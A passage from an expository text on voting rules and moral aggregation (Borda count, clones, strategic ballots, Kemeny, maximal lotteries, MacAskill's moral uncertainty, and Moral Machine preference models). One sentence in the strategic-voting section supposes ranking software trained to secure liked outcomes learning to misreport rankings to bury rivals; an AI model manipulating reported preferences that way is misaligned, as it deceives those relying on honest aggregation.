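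The observer's ignorance is also a strong assumption. Someone who knows that z is almost the same as x would infer little from seeing z ranked between x and y.

### Near-copies of an alternative

Clones are alternatives so alike that every voter ranks them next to each other. In the five-voter profile, a and c are clones. Suppose a is a new park, b is a library, and c is the same park without benches. The library beats the park 3 to 2. Adding the park without benches, which every voter ranks below the original, makes the original park win 7 to 6.

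The library's supporters can respond by proposing a second library with shorter opening hours, which everyone ranks just below the first. The table shows what happens as both sides keep adding proposals like this. Throughout, two voters prefer any park to any library, and three prefer any library to any park.

| Versions of the park | Versions of the library | Best park's score | Best library's score |
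|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| 3 | 2 | 14 | 14 |
| 4 | 2 | 19 | 17 |

Suppose 60 percent of voters rank every library above every park, the other 40 percent do the reverse, and all voters agree on the order within each type. Under the Borda count, the top-ranked park wins if twice the number of parks exceeds three times the number of libraries. By the same arithmetic, a 10 percent minority could defeat the majority's only proposal by putting forward ten versions of its own.

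This assumes that voters agree on which version is best. If there are two parks and each voter orders them at random, each park gets 4.5 points on average and the library wins with 6. Slightly worse decoys are therefore more useful to a faction than equally good copies. Plurality has the opposite problem. Similar candidates split first-place votes, so a faction does better to nominate only one.

The best defence is that a neutral body can settle the list of alternatives before anyone votes and merge those that are nearly identical. This may work well for a committee with six proposals. But someone has to decide how similar two proposals must be to count as one, and the Borda count has no rule for that. Near-duplicate outputs in training data raise the same difficulty on a much larger scale.

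### Insincere ballots

The three voters who prefer b can also get b elected without changing the list, by pretending that a is their last choice.

| Ballots | a | b | c | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is sincere | 7 | 6 | 2 | a |
| b's supporters submit b, c, a | 4 | 6 | 5 | b |
| a's supporters also submit c, a, b | 2 | 6 | 7 | c |

Two of the three would be enough, since b would then have 6 points, a 5 and c 4. The last row shows how the two supporters of a can respond. They prefer c to b, so once a has no chance, they gain by ranking c first. Then c wins, even though all five voters prefer a to c.

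The usual defence is that no reasonable rule is immune to manipulation. Gibbard in 1973 and the economist Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. It covers rules that return a single winner for every profile, without using chance, and under which at least three alternatives can win. Any such rule either has a dictator, a voter whose favourite among the possible winners always wins, or is open to manipulation. A rule is open to manipulation if, in at least one profile, some voter can get a result they prefer by submitting a false ranking.

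The theorem allows some rules to be less vulnerable than others. In the five-voter profile, a's supporters cannot defeat b under majority rule by submitting false ballots. Dasgupta and Maskin show that majority rule resists such manipulation more generally if the permitted ballots, including false ones, cannot form a cycle. Voters who all prefer y to the Condorcet winner x are a minority, and their honest ballots already rank y above x, so they cannot make y beat x by lying.

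The Borda count has a similar guarantee against strategic voting, but under stranger conditions. Suppose the only permitted ballots are x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y. A voter who sincerely holds the first gains nothing from submitting either of the others, because y, z, x hurts x and leaves the gap between y and z unchanged, while z, x, y gives the most points to the voter's last choice. Dasgupta and Maskin (2019), in *Elections and Strategic Voting*, prove that for three candidates, majority rule and the Borda count are the only rules that can combine this protection with conditions such as anonymity and neutrality when every candidate comes second on some permitted ballot. Real voters' preferences rarely fit those three ballots, so the result supports the Borda count more in theory than in practice.

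Collecting ratings instead of rankings would make exaggeration easier. A voter who thinks two candidates deserve 8 and 7 out of 10 has a reason to report 10 and 1, even if nobody else is running.

Dasgupta and Maskin argue that strategic voting matters because it distorts the information the rule uses and burdens voters, who have to work out what everyone else will do. Both problems are smaller when the rule uses rankings inferred from surveys or past choices instead of ballots. Survey respondents usually don't know which alternatives the rule will compare, so they can't tell which one to place last. Their answers may also affect many decisions, so a lie that helps them in one could hurt them in another.

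The burden mostly disappears in this case, but distortion can remain. People who know what a survey is for can exaggerate their answers, either alone or as an organised group. Whoever chooses the respondents or the alternatives can influence the result even if every answer is honest. Software that reports rankings on a person's behalf may learn to bury strong rivals, as b's supporters did, if its developers train it to secure outcomes that the person likes.

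### Kemeny, Nanson and maximal lotteries

Some rules avoid several of these objections by always electing a Condorcet winner if there is one. Such a winner still beats every remaining alternative after a losing one drops out, and it also beats any copies of a loser. The Kemeny rule, Nanson's method and maximal lotteries all choose b for the five voters, with or without c. None of them chooses alternative a, which was attractive as a compromise, and they behave differently when there is no Condorcet winner.

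The Kemeny rule selects the ranking with the smallest total Kendall tau distance to the ballots. The Kendall tau distance between two rankings is the number of pairs they put in opposite orders. For example, the rankings a, c, b and b, a, c disagree about a and b and about b and c, so their distance is 2. For the five voters, the Kemeny ranking is b, a, c.

The following profile of nine voters has a cycle:

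| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | x, y, z |
| 3 | y, z, x |
| 2 | z, x, y |

Here x beats y by 6 to 3, y beats z by 7 to 2, and z beats x by 5 to 4. The Kemeny ranking is x, y, z, which overrules only the narrowest majority. Its total distance is 10.

Deleting the alternative at the bottom of a Kemeny ranking never changes the order of the rest, because a better order for them would also have made the full ranking better. But clones can change the result. Suppose five near-copies of x are added, making six versions. The ranking that puts them all above y and z now contradicts the majority preference for z over x six times, once for each version. Ranking z first, then the versions of x, then y reduces the total distance by one, so z wins. Finding the best ranking is also NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm is fast on every large profile.

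Nanson's method stays closer to Borda. It calculates the Borda scores, eliminates every alternative below the average, and repeats with those left. It is easy to compute. For the five voters the average is 5, so the method eliminates c, which has 2 points, and b then beats a by 3 to 2. The placement of c between a and b on two ballots no longer decides which of them wins. A Condorcet winner always scores above average, so it survives every round. In the nine-voter cycle, x and y have 10 points each and z has 7, so the method eliminates z, and x then beats y.

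Its weakness is monotonicity, which the Borda count satisfies. Suppose seven voters rank four alternatives:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | w, x, y, z |
| 2 | x, y, w, z |
| 2 | z, w, x, y |
| 1 | y, z, x, w |
| 1 | y, w, z, x |

The scores are 11 each for w, x and y, and 9 for z, so only z is below the average of 10.5 and goes out. x then has 8 points, w has 7 and y has 6, so y goes out next, and w beats x by 4 to 3. But w loses if the voter who ranked it last moves it up one place, above x. The scores become 12 for w, 11 for y, 10 for x and 9 for z, so x and z both go out, and w faces y instead of x and loses by 4 to 3.

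Maximal lotteries handle cycles by assigning each alternative a probability of winning instead of naming a winner directly. Let M be the table of head-to-head margins, where M(x, y) is the number of voters who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x. A lottery p is maximal if pᵀMq ≥ 0 for every lottery q. This means that if one alternative is drawn from p and another from any lottery q, the expected margin of the first over the second is never negative. A Condorcet winner gets probability 1, and in the three-voter cycle each alternative gets one third. Linear programming can find the probabilities efficiently even when there are many alternatives.

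In the nine-voter cycle, the lottery gives x five ninths, z three ninths and y one ninth, so the expected margin against each alternative is zero. Maura-Rivero and colleagues note that clones don't affect the rule either, so the five extra copies that made x lose under the Kemeny rule would leave the combined chance of all versions of x at five ninths. They also cite a proof that maximal lotteries are the only rule to satisfy versions of Arrow's main conditions adapted to lotteries.

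The lottery's obvious drawback is that the same ballots can produce different winners on different draws. Its probabilities can also look odd to anyone who thinks in terms of average rank. The Borda count ties x and y and puts z last, but the lottery makes z three times as likely to win as y. Small changes in the ballots can have large effects. If one of the three voters who rank y, z, x moves x above z, x becomes the Condorcet winner and its probability rises from five ninths to 1, while its Borda score rises only from 10 to 11.

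## Voting on moral questions

A voting rule treats answers to a moral question exactly as it treats colours or parks, but the meaning of the result is less obvious. Suppose a hospital asks a thousand people to rank three ways of allocating a scarce drug, and one policy wins the Borda count. A cautious conclusion is that this policy has the best average rank among these thousand people. Someone might go further and conclude that the policy is probably the right one, or that the hospital may adopt it because everyone had an equal say.

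The cautious conclusion only describes opinion, so it needs just honest ballots and correct arithmetic. It doesn't imply either of the others, since an accurate count of opinion in a slave-owning society might well have favoured slavery. To claim that the vote discovers the right answer, the hospital would have to treat the ballots as noisy reports of a moral truth, which is hard to justify. To claim that the procedure is fair, it wouldn't have to show that voters are right about anything, but it would have to explain why these people should decide, why they should choose among these three policies, and why the Borda count should settle their disagreements.

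### Theories as voters

A single person who is unsure which moral theory is true can face a similar problem. The philosopher William MacAskill proposed treating the theories as voters, and *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) develops the proposal in detail.

Where possible, they prefer instead to multiply the value each theory gives an action by the person's credence in that theory (how probable she thinks it is) and add up the results. This works only if the theories measure how much better one action is than another, in comparable units. Kant's ethics arguably ranks murder as worse than lying, and lying as worse than failing to help someone, without specifying which gap is bigger. Utilitarianism and a theory of rights disagree about killing one person to save fifty, but there may be no common unit for how much is at stake under each.

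When theories provide only rankings, MacAskill and his co-authors use a Borda count in which each theory's weight is the person's credence in it:

Score of x = sum over theories of credence × (number of alternatives ranked below x − number ranked above x).

In one example, a judge named Julia is confident that a murder defendant is innocent. If she acquits him today, a crowd will riot and kill several people. With a retrial, he would be acquitted later, when a riot is much less likely.

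| Theory | Credence | Convict | Retrial | Acquit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 35% | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| Common-sense morality | 34% | −2 | +2 | 0 |
| Deontology (duty-based ethics) | 31% | −2 | 0 | +2 |
| Weighted score | | −0.60 | +0.68 | −0.08 |

The retrial wins, and all three theories rank it first or second. If Julia followed only the theory she finds most credible, she would convict an innocent man, which the other two theories, with a combined credence of 65 percent, rank last.

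Subtracting the number of alternatives ranked above x can change the order only if a theory ranks some alternatives equally. In that case, the subtraction keeps each theory's scores adding up to zero, so no theory gains influence just because it has ties.

### Changing one's mind

The retrial also wins the majority comparisons, by 65 to 35 against conviction and by 69 to 31 against acquittal, so Julia's case gives no reason to prefer the Borda count to a Condorcet method. MacAskill and colleagues prefer the Borda count because of what happens when someone's credences change. They propose a condition called Updating Consistency, which applies when a theory ranks x above y and x is ahead of y overall. Raising one's credence in that theory, while reducing the others in proportion, should not then put y ahead.

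In one counterexample, a military commander has four ways of getting aid through enemy territory. She has some credence in each of five theories, and then hears new arguments for the last one.

| Theory's ranking | Weight before (out of 16) | Weight after (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | 5 | 5 |
| d, a, b, c | 3 | 3 |
| d, a, c, b | 3 | 3 |
| b, c, d, a | 4 | 4 |
| c, d, b, a | 1 | 5 |

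The Simpson–Kramer method, a Condorcet method, picks the alternative whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest. Before the update it picks d, which loses to c by 4. Afterwards it picks b, whose worst defeats are by only 2, while d now loses to c by 8. Yet the only theory to gain weight ranks d above b. Under the Borda count, the winner changes from a, with 27 points, to d, with 32. The theory that gained weight ranks a last and d second, so the change is an improvement by its standards.

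This is another form of the no-show paradox, so Moulin's theorem extends the objection to every Condorcet method. The argument is good, but it doesn't establish the Borda count on its own. The theorem doesn't apply with three alternatives, and any rule that gives fixed points for each position, including plurality, satisfies Updating Consistency. To single out the Borda count, MacAskill and his co-authors add Young's cancellation axiom, so their argument is also subject to the dispute about which ballots should cancel.

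Under cancellation, if someone divides her credence equally between a theory that ranks a, b, c and one that ranks c, b, a, all three alternatives tie, even though b looks like the safe choice. The book replies that favouring b would be a kind of risk aversion, and that people should be neutral about moral risk. That may be right for one person who is unsure which theory is right, but it is less convincing for a society split into two camps, where b is attractive because neither side has to accept its worst outcome.

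The Borda count's vulnerability to insincere voting doesn't matter in this setting. Julia knows how each theory ranks the verdicts, so she doesn't have to rely on voters to report their rankings honestly.

### Two ways to flick a switch

Near-copies of an alternative cause as much trouble with theories as with people. *Moral Uncertainty* illustrates this with Sophie, who sees a runaway train heading for five workers. She can do nothing, flick a switch so that the train kills one worker on another track, or push a large man in front of it. Her credences are:

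- 40 percent in utilitarianism, which ranks flicking first, pushing second and doing nothing last;
- 30 percent in a simple Kantian theory, which ranks doing nothing first and the other two equal;
- 30 percent in a more sophisticated Kantian theory, which ranks doing nothing first, flicking second and pushing last.

Now suppose that the switch can go left or right, with the same effect.

| Score, in percentage points | Do nothing | Flick the switch | Push the man |
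|---|---|---|---|
| One way to flick | 40 | 50 | −90 |
| Two ways to flick | 60 | 50 each | −160 |

Adding an extra way of flicking the switch makes doing nothing the winner. Doing nothing gains 60 points because the two Kantian theories now rank one more alternative below it, and loses 40 because utilitarianism ranks one more above it.

The proposed repair gives each alternative a size, called its measure, with all the sizes adding up to one. A theory's score for x becomes the total size of the alternatives below x minus the total size of those above. MacAskill explained size to Muehlhauser in *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty* by saying that drinking tea tomorrow covers more possibilities than drinking tea with one's left hand tomorrow at 3pm. If Sophie's three alternatives each have size one third, and the two ways of flicking share their third, the scores are the same before and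 after the split, and flicking wins by 16⅔ to 13⅓.

Once the sizes are set, this makes the result independent of how finely Sophie divides an alternative, but someone has to set the sizes. If she starts with four alternatives of equal size, doing nothing wins, and it still wins if she then merges the two ways of flicking. Flicking beats doing nothing exactly when the size of pushing the man is more than two sevenths. Whether Sophie should flick the switch therefore depends on the size of an act that scores far below the other two. Unless there is an independent way to measure possibilities, the repair replaces an arbitrary division of alternatives with an arbitrary choice of sizes.

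A more radical version of the rule scores each alternative against every conceivable action, not just the available ones. This keeps the result from changing when an alternative drops out, but it has the serious drawback that a very unlikely theory can decide the result. Suppose someone has 99 percent credence in a theory that ranks a above b and 1 percent in one that ranks b above a. If the unlikely theory puts more than 99 times as many steps between the two as the likely one does, b beats a. MacAskill told Muehlhauser that this seemed to him like faking information about preference strength that the theories don't contain.

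### People in place of theories

MacAskill does not recommend the Borda count for political elections. In the same interview he favours the Schulze method, a Condorcet method that is much less vulnerable to strategic voting and whose result doesn't change when copies of a candidate are added. His argument for using Borda with moral theories therefore needs more support before anyone applies it to people. Unlike theories, people can lie, usually have a claim to equal weight, and can be treated unfairly by a voting procedure.

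Kuilman, Andriamahery and colleagues (2023), in *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, tried the method on data about real people. They used answers from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which respondents decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. Of 1.3 million respondents, they kept the 51,122 who answered all 13 dilemmas, leaving out anyone who had taken part more than once. They then checked each choice against six principles:

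- save the most lives, including animals;
- save the most human lives;
- save the most years of human life;
- sacrifice the car's passengers instead of pedestrians;
- do the same, but never swerve if self-sacrifice is impossible;
- save pedestrians who are crossing legally.

The researchers used the percentage of a respondent's choices that clearly fitted a principle as that person's credence in it. They then allotted seats in imaginary 100-member parliaments in proportion to these credences. Some parliaments represented a single respondent, and another the population average. The parliaments decided the dilemmas by majority vote, by a Borda count, or by letting the largest bloc decide. For each decision, the researchers counted how many of the six principles it respected and how many it violated.

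The Borda count respected more principles on average, but the standard deviation was about one principle under every method. Kuilman and colleagues thought it would be misleading to present Borda as significantly better, because the results depended so much on how they had formulated the principles.

Their caution is justified. The study is also limited because each dilemma had only two alternatives, and with two alternatives and no ties the Borda count is the same as majority rule. It differed here because members whose principle favored neither side could give both sides zero points. The result is therefore better evidence about how to handle abstentions than about whether second and third places should count.

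The list of principles also affects who has power in the parliament. Three of the six are versions of utilitarianism, and a choice that saves more people often fits all three, so it can earn utilitarians seats under each. Virtue ethics has no seats because the researchers could not find a good way to formalise it. Answers from people who think in terms of virtue were still counted, but as support for principles those people may not hold.

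### When preferences make the moral facts

So far, voting on a moral question has been a way either to estimate the right answer or to decide without one. *Aggregating Moral Preferences* (Adler 2016) considers ideal-adviser theories, on which one thing is morally better than another because people would prefer it if they were rational, well informed and impartial. If all these idealised advisers prefer x to y, they cannot be mistaken, because their agreement makes x better. This also gives a reason to weight the advisers equally, whereas more expert advisers might deserve more influence if their preferences were only evidence about morality.

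Some defenders of the view, such as the philosopher Michael Smith, argue that fully rational advisers would all agree, which would make voting unnecessary. Adler finds it just as reasonable to doubt this. An impartial, well-informed person might favour equality because it fits the values she grew up with, and someone with a different upbringing might not.

If advisers can disagree, a theory that bases moral facts on their rankings needs a rule for combining them. Adler adopts most of Arrow's conditions, including independence of irrelevant alternatives, but allows the moral ranking to leave some pairs incomparable. He proves that if every pattern of disagreement is possible and there are more than two alternatives, only one rule satisfies his conditions. Under this Unanimity Rule, x is at least as good as y only if every adviser thinks so. If two advisers rank a, c, b and three rank b, a,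 c, the rule makes a better than c and leaves b incomparable with both.

Majority rule becomes possible again if the advisers' disagreements can't form cycles. But Adler also requires the same pattern of preferences to produce the same moral ranking whatever the subject. If every pattern of disagreement is possible on enough subjects, this requirement brings back the Unanimity Rule for every subject.

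One solution is to give up independence, and the Borda count is the best-known rule that does so while still using only rankings. Adler is reluctant to do this because he thinks that whether a policy that makes people happier is better than one that protects their liberty should not depend on whether the government is also considering a health policy. But he accepts that the Unanimity Rule might leave so many pairs incomparable that giving up independence would be the less bad option.

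That argument is much stronger for real populations, where a single dissenter among thousands could block a comparison. But it shows only that we may have to give up independence, which many rules besides Borda also violate. Adding up ordinary people's survey answers also doesn't produce an ideal-adviser theory, because such a theory concerns what people would prefer under conditions that few respondents meet.

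### What exactly to combine

Julia's dilemma and the hospital's survey are different problems, although the same formula can be applied to both. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) distinguish three operations that people often treat as one when discussing automated moral decisions. Their example is software that decides whether to remove the photograph known as "Napalm Girl", which shows a naked child and documents the horrors of war.

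- **Value aggregation** weighs considerations such as the child's dignity and the picture's historical importance.
- **Uncertainty aggregation** combines verdicts across different possible facts or moral theories, according to how probable each is.
- **Social aggregation** combines the preferences or judgements of different people.

Julia's calculation is an example of uncertainty aggregation, and the hospital's is an example of social aggregation. Kuilman and colleagues do both at once when they average credences across respondents, which loses some information. An average credence of 50 percent in a principle could mean that everyone is torn, or that half the population is certain it is true and the other half certain it is false. The parliament would have the same seats either way, even though a compromise that suits a torn population might infuriate a divided one.

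Baum and Slavkovik argue that social aggregation cannot replace moral reasoning, because somebody must still decide who has a say, how to measure their views, and which rule to use. It may also be wrong to settle some decisions by aggregating views. If one person wants her phone to block nude images, a vote among all phone users seems irrelevant.

In *Finding Our Moral Values*, Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso (2025) use Paris as an example of how much it can matter who has a say. The city lets residents vote on how to spend part of its budget, but only 137,622 people, about 6.5 percent of residents, took part in 2023. Low turnout in such votes tends to benefit wealthier citizens. The paper proposes combining the value systems of the whole population and using the result to correct the vote.

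A value system in this sense has more structure than a ballot. It contains a set of values, a priority order among them, and functions that rate how good or bad each action is in terms of each value. The ratings are necessary because two people can both rank security first but disagree about whether gun control or owning a gun promotes it. A survey that asked only for a ranking of values would record them as agreeing.

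To combine value systems, Abia Alonso and colleagues look for the one that minimises

(d₁ᵖ + d₂ᵖ + … + dₙᵖ)^(1/p),

where dᵢ is its distance from person i's value system and p is at least one. If p is one, the formula minimises the total distance. As p grows, large distances count for more, until only the person furthest from the result matters.

The five-voter profile shows the effect when Kendall tau measures the distance between rankings. The ranking b, a, c has distance 2 from two voters and 0 from the other three, while a, b, c has distance 1 from everyone. With p = 1, b, a, c has the lower score, 4 against 5, and wins, which is the Kemeny result. With p = 2, a, b, c wins with √5 against √8, which is also the Borda order. If the majority grew from three voters to 300, a very large p would still choose a, b, c, but the Borda count would put b first. The choice of p is therefore a moral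 decision about how much protection to give people with unusual views, and using the Borda count makes one such decision implicitly.

### Mild and desperate preferences

*Moral Uncertainty* has a simple example of what rankings leave out, with two equally credible theories that each measure value on their own scale:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Theory 2 | 0 | 90 | 100 |

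One moral theory ranks three options a, b, c and another ranks them c, b, a, so the Borda count ties all three. Yet under each theory, b is nearly as good as the best option, while the other theory's top option is by far the worst. This makes b attractive even if we don't know how the two theories' scales compare. If both scales run from 0 to 10, b scores 9 under each theory, while a and c each score 10 under one and 0 under the other. MacAskill and his co-authors therefore reject the Borda count when theories provide information about how far apart the options are.

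Ignoring the strength of preferences can also cause problems over a series of decisions. Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, argues that the Borda count and other methods that avoid comparing value between theories can recommend a sequence of choices that is worse than an alternative according to every theory. For example, suppose three equally credible theories bear on three yes-or-no decisions. Each theory slightly favours yes on two decisions and strongly favours no on the third, which is different for each theory. The Borda count chooses yes every time, by two to one. If each theory's strong preference outweighs its two slight ones combined, all three theories rank saying no every time above saying yes every time.

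Most residents might slightly prefer new benches to a wheelchair ramp, while a few cannot enter the library without the ramp. Rankings don't show this difference in strength. Distortion measures how much average utility can be lost as a result. It is the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility of the option a rule selects.

One argument for using only rankings is that any method that uses strength of preference needs a scale, and the choice of scale can decide the result. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate this with a scale that treats every theory's best alternatives as equally good and their worst as equally bad. Suppose someone has 99 percent credence in a form of utilitarianism whose worst outcome is 10 billion lives of agony, and 1 percent in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. On this scale, she must not lie to a murderer at her door,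 even to save her family. MacAskill and colleagues recommend giving every theory the same variance instead, which reduces the influence of theories that sort nearly everything into very good and very bad. That seems better, but it is still a convention about how much influence each theory should have.

Ratings have further problems when the voters are people. They reward exaggeration, and someone who feels very strongly about how strangers dress should not get more say on the matter than anyone else. Adler adds that moral preferences may not have comparable strengths. It makes sense to say that curing Ron's chronic headaches would make a bigger difference to his life than a larger television would, but it would be strange to say that he should donate to Oxfam instead of Greenpeace because it would give him more moral satisfaction.

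Adler seems right about moral satisfaction, but he goes too far in treating moral goodness as purely a matter of ranking. People often say that murder is much worse than lying, and they don't mean that murder frustrates them more. His examples do show that strength of preference matters for different reasons in different votes. When voters report what is at stake in their own lives, as with the ramp, ignoring strength leaves out much of what a fair decision should consider. When they give impartial opinions about how other people should act, ignoring strength loses less, and counting it is more likely to reward fervour. Many moral questions, including who should get a scarce drug, involve both personal stakes and impartial opinions.

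The Borda count treats each step down a ballot as an equal difference in strength of preference, so it makes most sense when strength matters but only rankings are available. Anyone who thinks that moral preferences have no strength has little reason to count the alternatives ranked between two others. When strength can be measured, the count is an unnecessarily crude estimate of it.

### Borda as a reference rule

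A reference rule is a voting rule whose result serves as the standard for judging another method. The justification for using the Borda count this way depends on the purpose. If the purpose is to describe opinion, the Borda score gives the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers an alternative to a randomly chosen rival, so a researcher who wants to know that chance has good reason to use it. But the Copeland and Kemeny results describe the same people just as accurately, so a method that disagrees with the Borda count doesn't necessarily misrepresent their opinions.

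Using the Borda count as a standard of fairness also requires a neutral body to settle the list of alternatives, because adding near-copies of an alternative can change the winner. It requires a reason to let broad acceptability override a majority's first choice, preferably one that the people affected would accept. The case for using the Borda count as a standard of moral truth is the weakest of the three, since it depends on the noisy-vote argument.

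Computing the Copeland and Kemeny results as well is always a sensible precaution. If they agree with the Borda count, the choice among the three rules matters little. If they don't, anyone who treats the Borda result as correct has to explain why the positions of other alternatives should determine which of the top two wins. The best available explanation is Dummett's, that those positions roughly indicate how strongly people feel.

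## Combining many people's moral preferences into one model

A voting rule takes people's rankings of the alternatives as input, but for many moral decisions those rankings are unavailable. A driverless car with failed brakes has a fraction of a second to respond, and the combination of people in its path may not have appeared in any survey. Noothigattu and colleagues built a system for such cases using answers to the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a driverless car should spare. The system predicts how the respondents would rank any set of outcomes and chooses a winner without counting individual ballots.

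### Four steps

1. Data collection: people compare pairs of alternatives.
2. Learning: an algorithm uses each person's answers to fit a model of that person's preferences over all possible alternatives, including ones the person never saw.
3. Summarisation: the algorithm combines the individual models into one summary model.
4. Aggregation: when a dilemma arises, the system derives an anonymous profile from the summary model for the alternatives at hand and applies a voting rule to it.

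In the third step, the algorithm combines the 1.3 million separate models in advance, because polling them in an emergency would take far too long. The fourth step is used only when no technical way of avoiding harm is left and the law doesn't settle the matter.

According to *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), the website gathered 40 million decisions in ten languages from people in 233 countries and territories. Noothigattu and colleagues used 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each. They described each alternative by 22 numerical features. One is whether the characters are passengers or pedestrians, another is whether they are crossing legally, and the other twenty are counts of each type of character, such as pregnant women, male athletes and dogs. They added the total number of characters as a 23rd feature.

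### From answers to weights

The second step uses a random utility model, in which a voter's ranking comes from sorting the alternatives by utilities that contain random noise. In the version named after L. L. Thurstone and Frederick Mosteller, the utility of an alternative x follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) with its peak at μₓ and a variance of ½, and the noise in one alternative's utility is independent of the noise in another's. The value at the peak is the modal utility. The difference between two such utilities has a variance of 1, so

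probability that the voter prefers x to z = Φ(μₓ − μ_z),

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. Equal modal utilities give a probability of one half, and a gap of 1 gives about 84 percent.

Condorcet's model of noisy voters assumed that a voter was equally likely to rank any pair of options correctly. *Random Utility Theory for Social Choice* (2012) criticises that assumption for ignoring strength of preference, which a random utility model represents by the size of the gap between two options' average utilities. The Plackett-Luce model is a random utility model that draws its noise from a Gumbel distribution, a slightly lopsided bell curve that makes the probability of a whole ranking easy to calculate.

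To cover alternatives the voter has never seen, Noothigattu and colleagues assume that modal utility is a weighted sum of the features:

μₓ = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β_d x_d, or β·x for short.

The weights β then completely describe the voter. In a simplified version with two features, the number of people spared and whether they are crossing legally, Ana's weights might be 0.5 per person and 0.8 for legality. For her, sparing three people crossing illegally has a modal utility of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, and sparing two crossing legally has 2 × 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.8. The model predicts that she would spare the three with probability Φ(−0.3), or about 38 percent.

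Nobody observes Ana's weights, so the algorithm estimates them by maximum likelihood, choosing the weights that make her actual answers most probable. If she chose xⱼ over zⱼ in comparison j, it maximises

log Φ(β·(x₁ − z₁)) + log Φ(β·(x₂ − z₂)) + … + log Φ(β·(xₙ − zₙ)).

This function is concave, so a search can't get stuck on a lower peak. That makes it practical to fit more than a million voters.

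The size of Ana's weights reflects how consistently she chooses. If all her weights were doubled, her favourite in every comparison would stay the same, but the model would predict that she chooses it more reliably. If some set of weights reproduces all her answers, larger weights in the same proportions fit even better, so the likelihood has no maximum. This can easily happen with 23 features and about 14 answers. The size of the estimate then depends on when the search stops, or on a penalty for large weights, and not only on Ana's answers.

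### Averaging the voters

Ideally, the summary model would give each ranking the same probability as the average of all the individual models. Noothigattu and colleagues found no straightforward way to calculate the weights that come closest to this, so they match utilities instead. The summary model is another Thurstone-Mosteller model, and its weights are the plain average of the voters' weights:

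β̄ = (β₁ + β₂ + … + β_N) / N, where βᵢ now stands for all the weights of voter i.

They prove that this choice minimises, for every alternative at once, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the average of the voters' utilities and the summary's utility. This divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

Suppose the only other voter is Ben, who gives 0.9 per person and nothing for legality. The averaged weights are 0.7 and 0.4, so the three people crossing illegally score 2.1 and the two crossing legally score 1.8. The summary model therefore spares the three. Under this model, the probability that a voter would agree is Φ(0.3), or about 62 percent, while the average of Ana's 38 percent and Ben's 82 percent is 60 percent. These two figures are close, but they can fall on opposite sides of 50 percent when voters disagree more sharply.

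Averaging people's weights is utilitarian in the economic sense. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) point out that when every utility is a weighted sum of the same features, the averaged weights give the average utility of every alternative. They justify adding utilities with the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. Harsanyi proved that if society's preferences obey the axioms of expected utility, and society is indifferent between two alternatives whenever every individual is, then social utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities.

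Harsanyi's theorem leaves open how to put different people's utilities on one scale. In the Moral Machine system, the scale of a person's utilities depends on how consistent their choices are. Someone who follows a simple rule without exception, such as always sparing passengers, gets large weights, while someone who finds the dilemmas hard and wavers gets small ones and has less influence on the average. This is questionable, because wavering may be a sign of careful thought. Rescaling everyone's weights to the same length would remove the difference, but it would be a convention, like giving every moral theory the same variance.

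### Why the rules agree

Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the choice of voting rule in the fourth step hardly matters after averaging, although the earlier objections and counterexamples show that choosing a rule is hard. Under a single Thurstone-Mosteller or Plackett-Luce model, the alternative with the highest modal utility is among the winners under every anonymous, neutral and monotonic rule. These rules include plurality, the Copeland rule and the Borda count. The system can therefore pick the alternative with the highest β̄·x without using ballots.

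The proof depends on a relation they call swap dominance. Alternative a swap-dominates b in a profile if every ranking with a above b has at least as large a share of voters as the same ranking with a and b exchanged. A Plackett-Luce model gives a small example. If the chances of a, b and c coming first are in the ratio 3 to 2 to 1, the model predicts these rankings among 60 voters:

| Ranking with a above b | Voters | Same ranking with a and b exchanged | Voters |
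|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 20 | b, a, c | 15 |
| a, c, b | 10 | b, c, a | 5 |
| c, a, b | 6 | c, b, a | 4 |

The left-hand number is larger in every row, so a swap-dominates b. Alternative a also wins under all three rules. It has 30 first places against 20 for b and 10 for c, it beats b by 36 to 24 and c by 45 to 15, and its Borda score is 81 against 64 for b and 35 for c.

The general proof has three parts.

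**A higher modal utility gives swap dominance.** Suppose μₐ ≥ μ_b, and let u > v be two possible utilities. Under the Thurstone-Mosteller model, the case where a gets u and b gets v is e^(2(u − v)(μₐ − μ_b)) times as probable as the reverse, and this factor is at least 1. The other alternatives' utilities are the same in both cases. Summing over all the draws that produce a given ranking with a above b therefore shows that this ranking is at least as probable as the one with a and b swapped. A similar calculation works for the Gumbel noise of the Plackett-Luce model.

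**A rule with the three properties can't choose b and reject a if a swap-dominates b.** Suppose it did. For each ranking with a above b, take the surplus of voters with that ranking over voters with the same ranking but a and b exchanged (5, 5 and 2 in the example). On those surplus ballots, move b up to just below a. By monotonicity, b still wins and a still loses. Then move a down to b's old position. A losing alternative can't win by moving down, so a still loses. These moves exchange a and b on all the surplus ballots, so the new profile is the old one with the two names swapped. Since b won in the old profile, neutrality requires a to win in the new one, which contradicts a's loss.

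The rule must select at least one alternative. The alternative with the highest modal utility swap-dominates all the others, so it must be among those the rule selects.

The theorem includes the phrase "among the winners" because a rule may also return other alternatives. For example, a rule that always declares all the alternatives tied has the three properties. The Borda count is more decisive because each surplus ballot gives *a* more points than *b*, so a single surplus ballot is enough to put *a* strictly ahead.

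### The agreement depends on averaging

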